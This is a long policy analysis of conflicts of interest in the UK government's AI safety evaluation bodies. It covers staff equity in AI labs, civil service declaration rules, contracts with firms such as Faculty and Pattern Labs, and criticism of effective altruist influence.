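Frontier labs pay many employees partly in equity, which staff earn over several years and usually keep when they leave. At Google DeepMind this means shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, which they can sell on a stock exchange. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies, and their staff could generally sell only when the company arranged or approved a sale. Instead of ordinary shares, OpenAI gave staff "profit participation units", which entitled them to part of its future profits. Someone who left a private lab for the civil service might therefore have been unable to sell for months, and might not have wanted to sell while the company's value was rising.

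Equity could also come with conditions. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI replied that it had never taken back anyone's equity, and it released former staff from the promise, with some exceptions. Such a promise could have conflicted with an evaluator's job, which involves finding faults in the company's models. It is arguable whether a confidential government report counts as criticism, but an evaluator with savings at stake might not have wanted to take the risk.

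Suppose an evaluator earns £90,000, within the range in the AI Security Institute's 2026 *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, and holds units in company A worth £400,000. A test result that lowered the value of A and its units by 1 per cent would cost the evaluator £4,000, or a little over two weeks' pay. Most results would have a much smaller effect, because the institute keeps many of them private and cannot block a release. The company's long-term success matters far more, because if the units quadrupled in value along with A, the evaluator would gain £1.2 million, more than 13 years' salary. Someone with that much to gain might unintentionally treat an ambiguous answer from A's model as harmless, or stop trying to break the model's safeguards a day too soon.

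The same units give the evaluator a reason to be hard on company B, a rival, because a damaging finding about B could send customers to A. Colleagues would find this bias harder to notice, since harsh findings look like good work at an institute that searches for dangers. But the incentive is limited, because a finding that made ministers or customers nervous about all advanced AI could also hurt A.

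A government that owns shares in an AI company can have the same conflict of interest as an official who does. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported early talks about giving the American government 5 per cent of OpenAI, and noted that the stake would give the government a vested interest when it considered limiting the release of an OpenAI model.

Selling shares does nothing about old friendships at the lab, or about the resentment of someone who left after a quarrel.

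### What the rules require, and of whom

The UK government's *Civil Service Management Code* (2015) lets civil servants own shares unless their work calls for limits. They may not take part in any decision that could affect the value of their investments, or use what they learn at work for private gain. They must declare any shareholdings that they could use their position to benefit, including those they know their partner or children have, and follow their department's instructions on keeping, selling or managing them. DSIT could therefore make a researcher sell shares without a special agreement like Hogarth's.

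The meaning of "decision" is less obvious in a laboratory. Someone has to choose which tests to run, how long to continue and which findings to report, and each choice could affect the company whose model is being tested. A sensible reading of the code would include these choices, even though evaluators do not decide whether a company releases a model.

The UK government's *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service* sets out more detailed rules. The government first published it in June 2022, a year before the taskforce began hiring, and updated it in November 2024. The current version applies to every grade, to fixed-term staff and to secondees. They must declare relevant interests before the department makes a formal offer, and keep the declaration up to date. Relevant interests include shares, past jobs and close working relationships, so a former lab employee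 with no equity may still have something to declare.

The guidance separates actual conflicts from potential and perceived ones. The department must remove an actual conflict, for example by changing the person's duties, having them stand aside or requiring them to sell the holding. It can allow a potential or perceived conflict to continue under safeguards such as closer supervision. An evaluator who holds units in A and is about to judge A's model has an actual conflict on any ordinary reading. It is harder to classify a former employee who has sold everything but still has friends at A.

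DSIT's normal conflicts policy covered all Frontier AI Taskforce appointments, but under the central guidance the minimum duties depend heavily on a person's status.

| Duty | Researcher below the senior civil service | Senior civil servant | Board member or minister's direct appointee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare relevant interests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confirm the declaration every year | Not required | Yes | Department publishes board members' interests yearly |
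| Disclose relevant shareholdings publicly | No | Only if on the departmental board | Yes, in a register or annual report |
| Disclose paid outside work publicly | No | Yes | Yes, if relevant to the role |

The boundary between the first two groups matters because the institute's pay system is unusual. In 2026 the institute's highest technical level paid £145,000, but only £71,525 of that was base salary, less than the £81,000 minimum it had advertised for a deputy director. A researcher at that level probably ranked below the senior civil service and was therefore exempt from the annual check, despite earning more than many senior civil servants.

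The line manager normally decides what to do about a declaration, and the guidance recommends that a second person check the decision. This is reasonable in most of government, where few managers have worked for the company in question. At the institute, the manager could be the evaluator's former colleague from the same lab and hold the same kind of units. In that case, someone outside the research teams should make the decision.

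The National Audit Office's *Managing conflicts of interest* (2024) sets a higher standard than the central guidance. It recommends a central online register, mandatory training and an annual declaration by all staff, not only senior ones. Annual declarations would be particularly useful at the institute because its work keeps changing. Shares in a small start-up might be irrelevant when a researcher joins but become a serious conflict two years later if the start-up then has a model worth testing.

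The institute's job adverts contain little about this. The 2026 research post involved reviewing labs' own risk assessments and advising on their claims before the labs decided whether to release a model. In the advert, the institute promised colleagues from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind and linked to the Civil Service Code, but did not mention shares. It also did not mention them in the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert that June, where it offered at least £230,000 and asked for the "independence required of a public institution". The institute may raise the subject in its information packs or after interviews, but a candidate who might have to sell a large holding would want to know before applying.

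### One evaluator and two companies

Suppose the institute asks the evaluator with £400,000 of units in A to test new models from both A and B. The evaluator belongs to a team of six specialists. Two hold units in A, two in B, and two have no stake in either.

The easiest remedy is for the evaluator to disclose the interest to the rest of the team, who can then check the evaluator's work more carefully. But the evaluator still has the incentive, and under the guidance disclosure alone is not enough to resolve an actual conflict.

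The manager could instead keep people from testing models built by companies they have a stake in. That would leave four people for each model, which is manageable. But two of those four would hold units in the other company. The rule would prevent people from being lenient towards their own company, but they would still have an incentive to be hard on its rival.

Keeping anyone with units away from both models would solve that problem, but it would leave two people to do the work of six, possibly in the few days before a release. They might miss a danger that a larger team would have found, which could be worse for the public than a slight bias.

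Selling the units would remove the financial incentive and keep the whole team at work. DSIT could order a sale, but it could not make A allow one or guarantee a buyer. The evaluator might have to ask A for permission to sell just before testing A's model, which would create another conflict of interest. Some recruits would also refuse the job rather than give up a possible £1.2 million. Fixing the price at the date of joining, as DSIT did for Hogarth, would make the job even less attractive to someone who expects the company to grow.

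Dividing the work is the best temporary solution. People with units could write the tests and agree how to score them before anyone sees either model. They could also run the automated parts. The two people without a stake would do the open-ended probing, where judgement matters most, and write the conclusions. This would be slower, and the institute would lose some of what a former employee knows about A's weak points. The institute would also have to stop the people with units from steering the tests towards dangers that A's models handle well, perhaps by having an outsider review the questions.

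TIME reported that the labs agreed not to keep logs of the institute's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. Researchers had worried that a company able to watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them. Anonymity also protects testers from pressure by a former employer. But it makes the institute's internal checks more important, because a lab may never learn that someone with a stake in a competitor tested its model, and so has no chance to object.

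In the autumn of 2023, losing even two researchers to recusal would have hurt the taskforce's work. The institute is now large enough to replace recused staff more easily, except in its smallest specialities, so it can apply stricter recusal rules than the taskforce could.

### What is on record for four senior recruits

Official accounts of the appointments of Jade Leung, Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal do not mention any shareholdings or recusals. The four may have had nothing to declare, or may have made full declarations that DSIT handled well in private. The lack of a public record is not evidence that any of them had a conflict or that DSIT dealt with one.

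The taskforce hired Leung from OpenAI, where she had worked since 2021, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025). There is no known public record of whether she held or sold OpenAI units, or stood aside from tests of its models. An OECD profile from her time at the company also describes her as a partner at Apollo Projects and an adviser to several start-ups. GovAI, the research group she helped to found, has listed her as an affiliate while she has been in government. Neither page shows whether she had a financial interest in these organisations when she became an official. If she had one that was relevant to her work, the rules required her to declare it to DSIT but not to the public.

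In August 2025, Leung became the Prime Minister's AI adviser while remaining at the institute. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) said she would help Britain benefit from advanced AI, but did not mention her interests. She replaced Matt Clifford (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). DSIT had published a long list of Clifford's investments, so the public knew much more about his finances than about hers. Leung may have had far less to disclose than Clifford, a professional investor, but a short statement that DSIT had reviewed her interests, with any recusals, would have been reasonable because she advised the Prime Minister on AI and helped run the body that tests it.

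Irving had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. There is no public information on whether he still held Alphabet shares when he joined, but he could easily have sold any he had. If the institute had permanently barred Irving, its chief scientist, from judging his past employers' models, he could not have assessed two of the three most important labs. A temporary bar, or a second opinion from a scientist with no connection to the lab, would have restricted his work much less.

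Summerfield had a long collaboration with DeepMind. The AI Security Institute's account of his background does not give the terms, so the collaboration could have been anything from writing papers together to a paid job with shares. He led work on AI's effects on society, so he may have been less involved in the tests that mattered most to DeepMind's launches.

Gal's case is different because he kept his post at Oxford while serving as the taskforce's research director. Under the guidance, civil servants must declare all paid outside work, and departments must publish senior civil servants' paid second jobs. DSIT (2024) listed only one official for April 2023 to March 2024, and that official had no connection with the taskforce. Gal's absence from the list does not show that DSIT broke a rule. He may not have been a senior civil servant, or Oxford may have lent him to the government and remained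 his main employer, in which case the post would not have been a second job. A university post is a much weaker reason to favour a lab than shares in it, unless the lab pays for the professor's research.

### What DSIT could have published

DSIT (2024) published registers of interests for its boards, committees and ministers' direct appointees, but not for ordinary staff. A freedom of information request would probably not have revealed much more. When DSIT released documents about Clifford in 2024, it withheld, as personal data, the value of an individual's shareholdings and the names of officials below the senior civil service.

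Australia, Singapore and Denmark, like Britain, do not routinely publish officials' interests, according to the *Conflicts of interest transparency cross jurisdictional comparison* by New Zealand's Public Service Commission. This is reasonable, because a junior researcher should not have to make family savings public.

Suzanne Ashman's case shows how little the government discloses even about a senior official with obvious conflicts of interest. After a career in venture capital, she became managing partner of Sovereign AI, a government fund that invests in AI companies, in May 2026. The fund's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) gives more detail about her recruitment than about her interests. It says that over 60 people took part in a five-stage competition and that ministers had no role in the choice. It says only that she stands aside from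 decisions that may overlap with her personal or financial interests, under arrangements agreed with the permanent secretary. It does not name any company or explain who takes those decisions instead.

An MP asked that month about Ashman's venture capital roles and personal connections. The minister's reply, *Sovereign AI Fund* (Narayan, 2026), repeated the assurance in nearly the same words and added that Ashman would chair the committee that makes individual investments up to a set limit. That role makes the missing details more important. The Sovereign AI statement did at least say that the permanent secretary had examined her interests and that she is recused from some decisions, while the announcement of Leung's job as adviser included no such information.

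Each year the institute could publish how many of its technical staff declared a financial interest in a frontier lab, how many sold it, and how many stood aside from a test. If the numbers were small enough to identify someone, it could combine the figures for different labs. Parliament could use these totals to judge whether the rules were working. They would be more useful than general assurances and less intrusive than a register of each researcher's interests.

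## Faculty AI and other paid contractors

The rules on declaring shares cover the institute's own staff, but much of its early testing work went to companies whose clients and suppliers have an interest in the results. Faculty, a London AI consultancy, drew the most criticism of any contractor. It won three contracts from the taskforce and the institute, worth about £1.8 million, while also selling services built on OpenAI's models.

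### Why the institute bought in evaluation work

The taskforce had about 14 researchers in the autumn of 2023, too few to cover every danger on its list. A biological weapons test needs questions written by someone who knows about pathogens, and a hacking test needs realistic targets. Hiring a specialist for each subject would have taken longer than the few months before the Bletchley summit.

In a notice that appears in Intelapp's *AI Strategic Business Partner*, the institute explained why it wanted a "strategic business partner" to support this work. It described a fast-moving field and asked for "flexibility and pace". It also wanted to stimulate a wider market for safety research, so it was spending part of its budget on creating the suppliers it would need later.

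Some contractors ran experiments with people. Stotles' *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute*, a page on a procurement website, lists a £210,281 contract for laboratory studies of how far language models help people with biology. Others wrote automated tests, and Stotles also lists a tender for a set of tests covering chemistry and biology. Red-teaming firms looked for ways around models' safeguards. Some contracts paid for people's time as much as for a product. Pattern Labs, an American security company, had to supply a research team that would meet one of the institute's researchers every week.

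### Faculty's history with government

Marc Warner co-founded Faculty in 2014 and ran it. The company mainly resells other companies' models, notably OpenAI's, and advises clients on using them, according to a *Guardian* article reposted by Rainbow Radio as *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones* (2025). It does not build frontier models. Faculty became prominent through its data analysis for Vote Leave, the official Brexit campaign in the 2016 referendum. Dominic Cummings, who directed that campaign, became Boris Johnson's chief adviser in 2019.

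The Canary (2020), a left-wing site hostile to the government, reported that Marc Warner's brother Ben, a data scientist and former senior employee of Faculty, joined Cummings in Downing Street after running the data modelling for the Conservatives' 2019 election campaign.

In March 2020 Downing Street brought in Faculty to build a COVID-19 data dashboard for the NHS and officials. Faculty developed it with the American data company Palantir, the New Statesman reported. Cummings also included Marc Warner in meetings of SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group. The housing ministry then gave Faculty a £400,000 contract to analyse data for its pandemic response. The ministry had held a competition for the contract, but no other company bid, according to Paul in *UK Gov Contract Awarded to Vote Leave AI Firm, Faculty*.

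The New European reported that Lord Agnew, a minister who oversaw the Government Digital Service, owned £90,000 of Faculty shares. The Week's *Vote Leave's AI firm handed government contracts worth £3m* reported that Cummings's private company had paid Faculty almost £260,000 over two years, and that neither would explain why.

Cummings left Downing Street in late 2020, almost three years before the taskforce hired Faculty, so these connections are poor evidence of how the company won that work. They do help explain why journalists looked closely at its later contracts. Unlike most of the taskforce's nonprofit partners, Faculty had closer ties to politicians and officials than to the AI safety community.

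### Three contracts, two without competition

| Dates | Value | Task | How DSIT chose Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September to 3 November 2023 | £487,325 | Safety research for the Bletchley summit | Direct award |
| 11 January to 11 April 2024 | £1,054,475 | Research on multimodal models, jailbreaking, biological data and spear-phishing | Direct award |
| 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025 | £298,630 | Survey of AI systems' weak points and safeguards | Tender through a list of approved suppliers |

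The first contract began more than a month before the government announced Faculty as a partner. DSIT's notice of the award, published in Contracts Finder (2023) on 4 October, describes the work only as a "link to a unique capability Faculty have". The contract expired the day after the summit closed.

The second contract covered four jobs, which Contracts Finder (2024) lists without further detail. Multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text. A jailbreaking pipeline is software that automatically tries to get past a model's safeguards, and spear-phishing is fraud using messages written for a particular victim. "Bio data obfuscation" probably meant disguising or hiding dangerous biological information.

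This contract cost about £81,000 a week. The total would have covered a year's salary for nearly eight researchers at £135,000, the top technical salary the institute was advertising. That comparison leaves out pensions, equipment and Faculty's overheads. The institute had only 23 technical researchers that winter and could not have found eight more at short notice.

DSIT awarded both contracts under a rule that lets a public body skip competition when, for technical reasons, only one company can do the work and there is no reasonable alternative. In the award notices, Find Tender's *AI Safety Research Services* and Find a Tender (2024), DSIT stated that only Faculty could supply the services but did not explain why. The real reason in September 2023 may have been the deadline set by the summit. A separate rule allows contracts without competition in cases of extreme urgency, but only when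 the buyer could not have foreseen the cause, and the government had called the summit itself.

The claim is harder to believe for the second contract. Three weeks after that contract began, Pattern Labs started work for the institute on cyber evaluation and "safeguarding analysis", which sounds close to jailbreaking. In its notice for the Pattern Labs contract, also on Find a Tender, DSIT stated that only Pattern Labs could do the work. The two jobs may have differed in ways the notices do not show. Even so, DSIT could have split Faculty's four tasks and let other companies bid for at least one of them.

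The paperwork for the second contract was also careless. DSIT used the price, "1054475", as the title of the Find a Tender notice and named the buyer as the Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy, which the government had abolished almost a year earlier. Someone looking for DSIT's AI contracts could easily have missed the notice.

DSIT bought the third contract more openly, giving suppliers until 16 September 2024 to bid, according to BidStats' *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024). The winner would map how attackers might get past the safeguards of selected closed-source models, whose developers keep their inner workings private. The institute expected the winner to be "a significant strategic collaborator" of its safeguards team. The award notices do not give the number of bids. Faculty's three contracts were worth £1.84 million in total, and 84 per cent of that came without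 competition.

### Military drones and OpenAI

On 7 January 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Faculty was developing AI for military drones as well as working on AI safety, the NHS and education (in print as Jolly 2025, *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech*). The main evidence was a press release from Hadean, a British start-up, about joint work with Faculty on identifying subjects, tracking moving objects and "autonomous swarming". The *Guardian* understood that this work did not include weapons targeting. Faculty would not say whether it was working on drones capable of lethal force, citing confidentiality agreements.

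Faculty replied that it helped defence clients build "safer, more robust solutions" under rigorous ethical policies and the Ministry of Defence's guidelines. It also pointed to ten years of AI safety work, including projects against terrorism and child sexual abuse. Two months later, its head of defence, Andrew van der Lem, said in *Faculty AI's defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech* (Coulter, 2025) that many people had "treated it as an advert". By then, about 70 of Faculty's roughly 400 employees worked on defence, and others could opt out.

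The drone work is weak evidence of a conflict of interest, because a company that writes drone software has no obvious reason to hide that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about biology. People can still reasonably object to a safety contractor working on drones.

Faculty's relationship with OpenAI is a better reason for concern. Faculty resold OpenAI's models and had tested one of them, o1, before release. It did not tell the *Guardian* which other companies' models it had tested. Coulter reported that Faculty also had a partnership with Mistral, a French developer, under which each would introduce potential clients to the other.

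The government had defended the choice of Faculty by saying that "they are not conflicted through the development of their own model". That is true, but selling OpenAI's models could also create a conflict. If Faculty discovered a simple trick that made an OpenAI model explain how to carry out a cyberattack, reporting it would help the institute but could worry Faculty's customers for that model and annoy a supplier it depended on. A similar discovery about a model from one of OpenAI's competitors might help Faculty's sales.

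How much this matters depends on the task. If Faculty delivered jailbreaking software, the institute's staff could run it on every company's models and check the results themselves. The survey of safeguards was more exposed to bias, because the institute would have had trouble noticing if Faculty left out a weakness. Faculty could also use what it learned about competing models from the survey in its other business. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, told the *Guardian* that companies with such broad AI interests had "questions to answer" about their independence and use of inside knowledge.

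The institute was also a small customer, as its two direct awards to Faculty were worth about 5 per cent of the company's £32 million sales in the year to March 2024. Faculty therefore had more to lose by upsetting its other clients and suppliers than by disappointing the institute. How much of Faculty's income depended on OpenAI is not public. Nobody has produced evidence that Faculty softened or slanted a test.

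### Why Faculty was still a defensible choice

In September 2023 the taskforce had eight weeks to prepare its demonstrations for the summit. Faculty already knew how to work for government, and some of its staff probably had security clearance, given its projects on defence and terrorism. A new recruit might have spent much of that time waiting for vetting, and a job would have been harder to end than a two-month contract. Rejecting every company with ties to a lab would also have left very few candidates.

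Contract terms offered some protection against conflicts of interest. The order form for the third contract, the AI Safety Institute's *AISI Safeguard Survey Partner* (2024), incorporates the government's standard terms, which require a supplier to avoid conflicts and report any that arise, and allow the buyer to end the contract over one. But the form lists no special terms, and it names two subcontractors, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa, whose interests would also have needed checking.

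Standard terms are a weak safeguard when a company may be surveying the weaknesses of products it sells. The institute could have required Faculty to list its commercial ties to model developers, keep the staff who managed those relationships away from the survey, and use the findings for no other purpose. It may have agreed some of these terms privately. DSIT would not discuss individual contracts with the *Guardian*.

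### Advising on AI and selling it

In 2019 Faculty won a £250,000 contract for a review of how government departments could adopt AI, according to The New European. Faculty sells AI to departments, so it would gain if the review encouraged them to buy more.

Faculty's government sales kept growing after the *Guardian* counted at least £26.6 million of public contracts. In August 2025 it won £1.5 million of work on trial AI projects connected with Britain's new relationship with the European Union (Contracts Finder, 2025). The next month a department hired it to help build central AI infrastructure, under a contract worth up to £6 million. According to the Contracts Finder notice, the department needed this work to meet the ambitions of the Prime Minister's AI Action Plan. Matt Clifford, who wrote that plan, had owned Faculty shares.

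There is no evidence that Faculty or Clifford shaped the plan to produce such contracts, and DSIT's safety testing had little to do with them. Natalie Bennett, a Green peer, was still seriously concerned that one company was winning so much government AI work while testing models for the institute, which she described as "doing both roles at the same time". A simple remedy for the advisory conflict would be to bar companies that advise on a spending programme from bidding for the work that follows.

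Accenture, the consultancy, agreed to buy Faculty in January 2026 and completed the purchase on 16 March. Accenture (2026) did not disclose the price, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Accenture To Buy UK AI Group Faculty In Billion Dollar Deal* put it at about $1 billion. Hogarth had already sold his stake. Marc Warner became Accenture's chief technology officer, and more than 400 Faculty staff moved with him. Accenture has about 784,000 employees and sells AI services around the world, so the institute would have far more clients and suppliers to check before hiring Faculty again.

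### Gryphon Scientific, Pattern Labs and the move to competition

Gryphon Scientific, an American life sciences consultancy, had two contracts worth £445,263 in total, according to Consolidate's *Gryphon Scientific*. The first, for £52,776 in October 2023, concerned the use of language models to speed up the life sciences. The second began in January 2024 at £267,618. According to Contracts Finder (2024), DSIT later extended it from eight weeks to twelve, and the price rose by 47 per cent to £392,487, roughly in line with the extra time.

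DSIT awarded the second contract without competition and gave the same reason as for Faculty, in Find Tender's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* (2024). The reason is more convincing here, because few companies combined long experience of biological threats with work on language models. Gryphon was not known to resell any lab's models. Like the safety nonprofits, it had some reason to exaggerate the risks it studied. Deloitte reportedly bought Gryphon's business in 2024.

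Pattern Labs had three contracts worth £1.21 million in total. The first, awarded directly, began in February 2024 at £195,434 and rose by half to £293,151 when DSIT extended it, according to Contracts Finder. The other two began in September 2024 through the list of approved suppliers. One paid £459,000 for tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks. The other paid £459,875 for new attacks on models' safeguards, defences against those attacks, and sets of harmful requests that a model should refuse.

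PublicTechnology found that Pattern Labs still described itself on LinkedIn as "operating in stealth mode". Its website advertised security that would let AI labs "push the frontier of technology" without fear of misuse or theft. AI labs were therefore its intended customers, a conflict of interest at least as direct as Faculty's. Yet Pattern Labs attracted much less criticism, probably because few people had heard of it and it had no connection with Brexit.

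By 2025 the institute had a much larger field of contractors to choose from. That July it awarded a contract for research and evaluations on cyber-attacks and autonomous AI to Rethink Priorities UK, part of a research nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism. The contract was initially worth £2.5 million and could grow to £5 million. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations. Quality counted for 70 per cent of the score and price for 20. The number of bids makes it hard to argue that evaluation work is still too specialised for competition, though it doesn't prove that Faculty had rivals in 2023, because the institute had helped to create a market in the meantime.

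## The charge of effective altruist influence

In September and October 2023, journalists and campaigners argued that effective altruists had gained too much influence over British AI policy. Some added that the same people were serving AI companies. The critics documented many connections, but they seldom showed that a connection had changed a decision. They also conflated several complaints that need different evidence.

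### Politico's article

Laurie Clarke made the best-known case for this charge in "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans", published by Politico on 14 September 2023, a week after the government named the taskforce's advisers. Clarke cited the advisers' backgrounds, the partner organisations' funding and the links between existential risk groups and officials. Critics of the industry continued to rely on the article. *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, by the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the social effects of AI, cites it and argues that fears about existential risk "often eclipsed" the harms of corporate control over AI.

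Clarke's critics did not all make the same objection. Mhairi Aitken, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, had argued that June that warnings of extinction were "significantly reshaping and redirecting conversations" about AI. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, has similarly complained that the subject draws attention away from more ordinary concerns. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member of the movement, rejects its philosophy, especially the weight some members give to people who might live in the far future.

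Andrea Miotti worked at Conjecture, one of the companies whose shares Hogarth had agreed to sell. Conjecture's leaders believed that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and wanted governments to restrain the labs, so Miotti is very unlikely to have thought that risk a distraction. A critic in his position might worry that the safety community was too friendly with the labs. Aitken's objection did not depend on any contact between the taskforce and the labs.

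### The Citizens' dossier

The Citizens, a nonprofit that works on democracy, data and disinformation, published its dossier shortly before the Bletchley summit. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) presented the same investigation to a wider audience on 30 October. Both linked to Clarke's article for some of their claims about Christiano's nonprofit, ARC. The three pieces are therefore less independent of one another than they might appear.

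In a dossier, The Citizens called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest" and profiled Paul Christiano, Matt Clifford, Yoshua Bengio and David Krueger. In September the government had named seven advisers and two senior researchers. The dossier showed strong links to effective altruism for two of those nine, Christiano and Krueger. It did not profile the three national security officials, the GP or Yarin Gal, the research director.

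The dossier described Christiano as "an integral part" of the taskforce, but he was an outside adviser with no known decision-making power. He did have ties to the movement. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, where he worked. At the time he was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a home with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who by 2023 was advising ARC. The dossier's source for the 2017 connections was Open Philanthropy's web page about the grant, which has a section on such relationships. Open Philanthropy had disclosed more about Christiano's connections than DSIT had.

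The Citizens also asked whether Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, still had a financial interest in the company. This was the most useful question in the dossier, because the taskforce was about to test OpenAI's models. According to Byline Times, DSIT did not respond.

The dossier's section on Clifford was weaker. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in his company, Entrepreneur First, in 2017 and again in a £130 million funding round in 2022. The dossier described him as "deep in Google money", but their investments were not Google's, and Suleyman had left Google by 2023 to run a competitor. Clifford had a reason to stay on good terms with both men, but he would not have gained directly if DeepMind's models had done well in a test.

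The dossier also cited Hassabis's attendance at a meeting of the government's pandemic advisers and a failed lawsuit over DeepMind's use of NHS data, neither of which involved Clifford. It did not mention Clifford's shares in Faculty, a much clearer conflict of interest that became public only a year later.

The main evidence against Bengio was that Google had given $10 million in three grants since 2016 to Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded. The money is relevant, because a director who hopes for another grant may hesitate to offend the donor. But the dossier treated it almost as a personal interest, although it went to an institute with many researchers. The same reasoning would disqualify Neil Lawrence, a prominent critic of the big technology companies, because he is the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge. Bengio had also signed a public letter in March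 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, which would have held back Google and other developers.

The Citizens had a better example of a personal interest. Bengio co-founded Element AI, which the software company ServiceNow bought in 2020. ServiceNow agreed to pay $10 million to key employees, including Bengio, and kept him as a research adviser. It also sold software to British government departments. The conflict was modest because ServiceNow was not one of the labs whose models the taskforce planned to test, but some of this money did go to him. Byline Times included the Google grants but left out Element AI.

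Byline Times also changed the claim about Krueger, describing the grants listed in the dossier as money he had "personally received", as if research funding were income. The dossier's better evidence of his own commitment to the movement was that he had mentored people for 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation.

The article described effective altruism as centred on "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate the money. That was one of the movement's early ideas, but it has little to do with Christiano or Krueger, who worked on AI safety directly.

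### The open letter to Sunak

On the day the Byline Times article appeared, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners published an open letter to the Prime Minister. The Trades Union Congress, the campaign group Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. The signatories called the Bletchley summit "a missed opportunity" and complained that it was closed to the people most affected by AI.

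The full text, which the TUC published, gives examples of such harms: an algorithm that fires someone, a lender that judges applicants by their postcode, and police forces that use discredited software to predict crime. The signatories wanted the people exposed to them to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" at the summit and in the work that followed. They did not ask for a particular number of seats or propose names.

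Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and several large union federations signed. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also lists as signatories Tabitha Goldstaub, who had chaired the government's AI Council, and Lawrence, who had been interim chair of the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The government had closed both advisory bodies that year.

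The letter criticises the summit's guest list, its focus on remote dangers and the growing power of a "handful of big tech companies". It does not mention effective altruism or the taskforce. In *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, Cantwell-Corn (2023) complained of the "domination of AI policy by narrow interests". Those interests could include effective altruists, but the signatories could object to the guest list without believing that effective altruists were influential.

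### The Lords committee's warning

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded in its February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*, that "the risk of regulatory capture is real and growing". The committee thought capture might come from lobbying, from officials relying on a narrow pool of private experts, or from groupthink, where one viewpoint dominates and nobody systematically challenges it.

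The committee's discussion of capture does not mention effective altruism. The committee mainly feared rules that would protect large AI companies from competitors. Several witnesses had their own reasons to raise this. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invested in AI start-ups and stood to gain from lighter rules, warned against a "government-protected cartel" based on speculative claims about risk. Lawrence gave a similar warning when he testified alongside Hogarth in September 2023. According to the Communications and Digital Committee transcript, he was concerned that the dominant companies wanted to keep AI systems closed so that nobody could disrupt their business.

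The committee recommended more secondments from industry, universities and civil society, with stronger safeguards. DSIT could appoint people to argue against its policies before it adopted them, measure how new rules affected competition, and consult publicly on technical standards. The committee also wanted the institute to appoint advisers from outside security, including ethicists and social scientists.

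The government's response did not satisfy the committee. Computer Weekly reported in May 2024 that the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, had criticised the lack of action to guard against capture in important public bodies. Donelan replied on 16 May that the government had brought in technical expertise "without compromising our impartiality". She pointed out that the institute would not determine regulation. She also cited its staff's experience at leading AI companies as reassurance, although that experience was part of what worried the critics. Her letter described no new safeguard against capture.

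### Shared ideology

Christiano's and Krueger's sympathies with effective altruism are well documented. Christiano had defended it on the movement's websites, and Krueger had worked for one of its organisations. Hogarth's "God-like AI" essay shows only that he feared advanced AI, as did many people outside the movement.

*Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) uses a definition of capture that includes "intellectual, ideological, or political forms of dominance". The Lords committee's worry about groupthink is close to this. Under such a definition, sincere, unpaid advisers with no shareholdings could capture the taskforce by making one set of risks seem like the only serious one.

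Showing that this happened would require evidence from inside the discussions, such as a memo recording that officials proposed work on discrimination and advisers from the safety community talked them out of it, or accounts from former staff of objections that nobody dared to raise. The published investigations contain no such evidence. The board's unpublished minutes are an obvious place to look for it.

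Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought the simpler explanation for the government's new interest in catastrophic risk was that events had changed people's minds. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Hinton left Google in May, and hundreds of experts signed public warnings that spring. Belfield worked in the field whose influence was in dispute, but the dates of these events can be checked independently. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a similar explanation for the wider debate, that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, which led to more concern about existential risk.

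Those dates partly support him. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, eleven days before the government announced Hogarth's appointment and three months before it named the advisers, so the board cannot have persuaded Sunak to hold it. But some of its future members could have spoken to ministers earlier, and Clifford was involved in designing the taskforce by June.

A politician alarmed by GPT-4 could have asked for stronger data protection, a law on deepfakes or a laboratory to test for bioweapons. The safety community had spent years preparing for the last of these, so its members may have strongly influenced the response even if they did not cause the alarm. Sunak did not adopt their most urgent tone. In his speech of 26 October he described existential risk as "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now".

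### Shared funders

Open Philanthropy had funded Krueger, ARC and most of the taskforce's other nonprofit partners. Critics inferred that its money gave the effective altruism movement influence over government. Open Philanthropy answered that organisations it supported favoured regulation that AI companies opposed.

This reply has some force. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later, according to the AI Now Institute, he was lobbying against a minor safety provision. A funder whose grantees campaign for rules like that is not simply serving the companies' interests.

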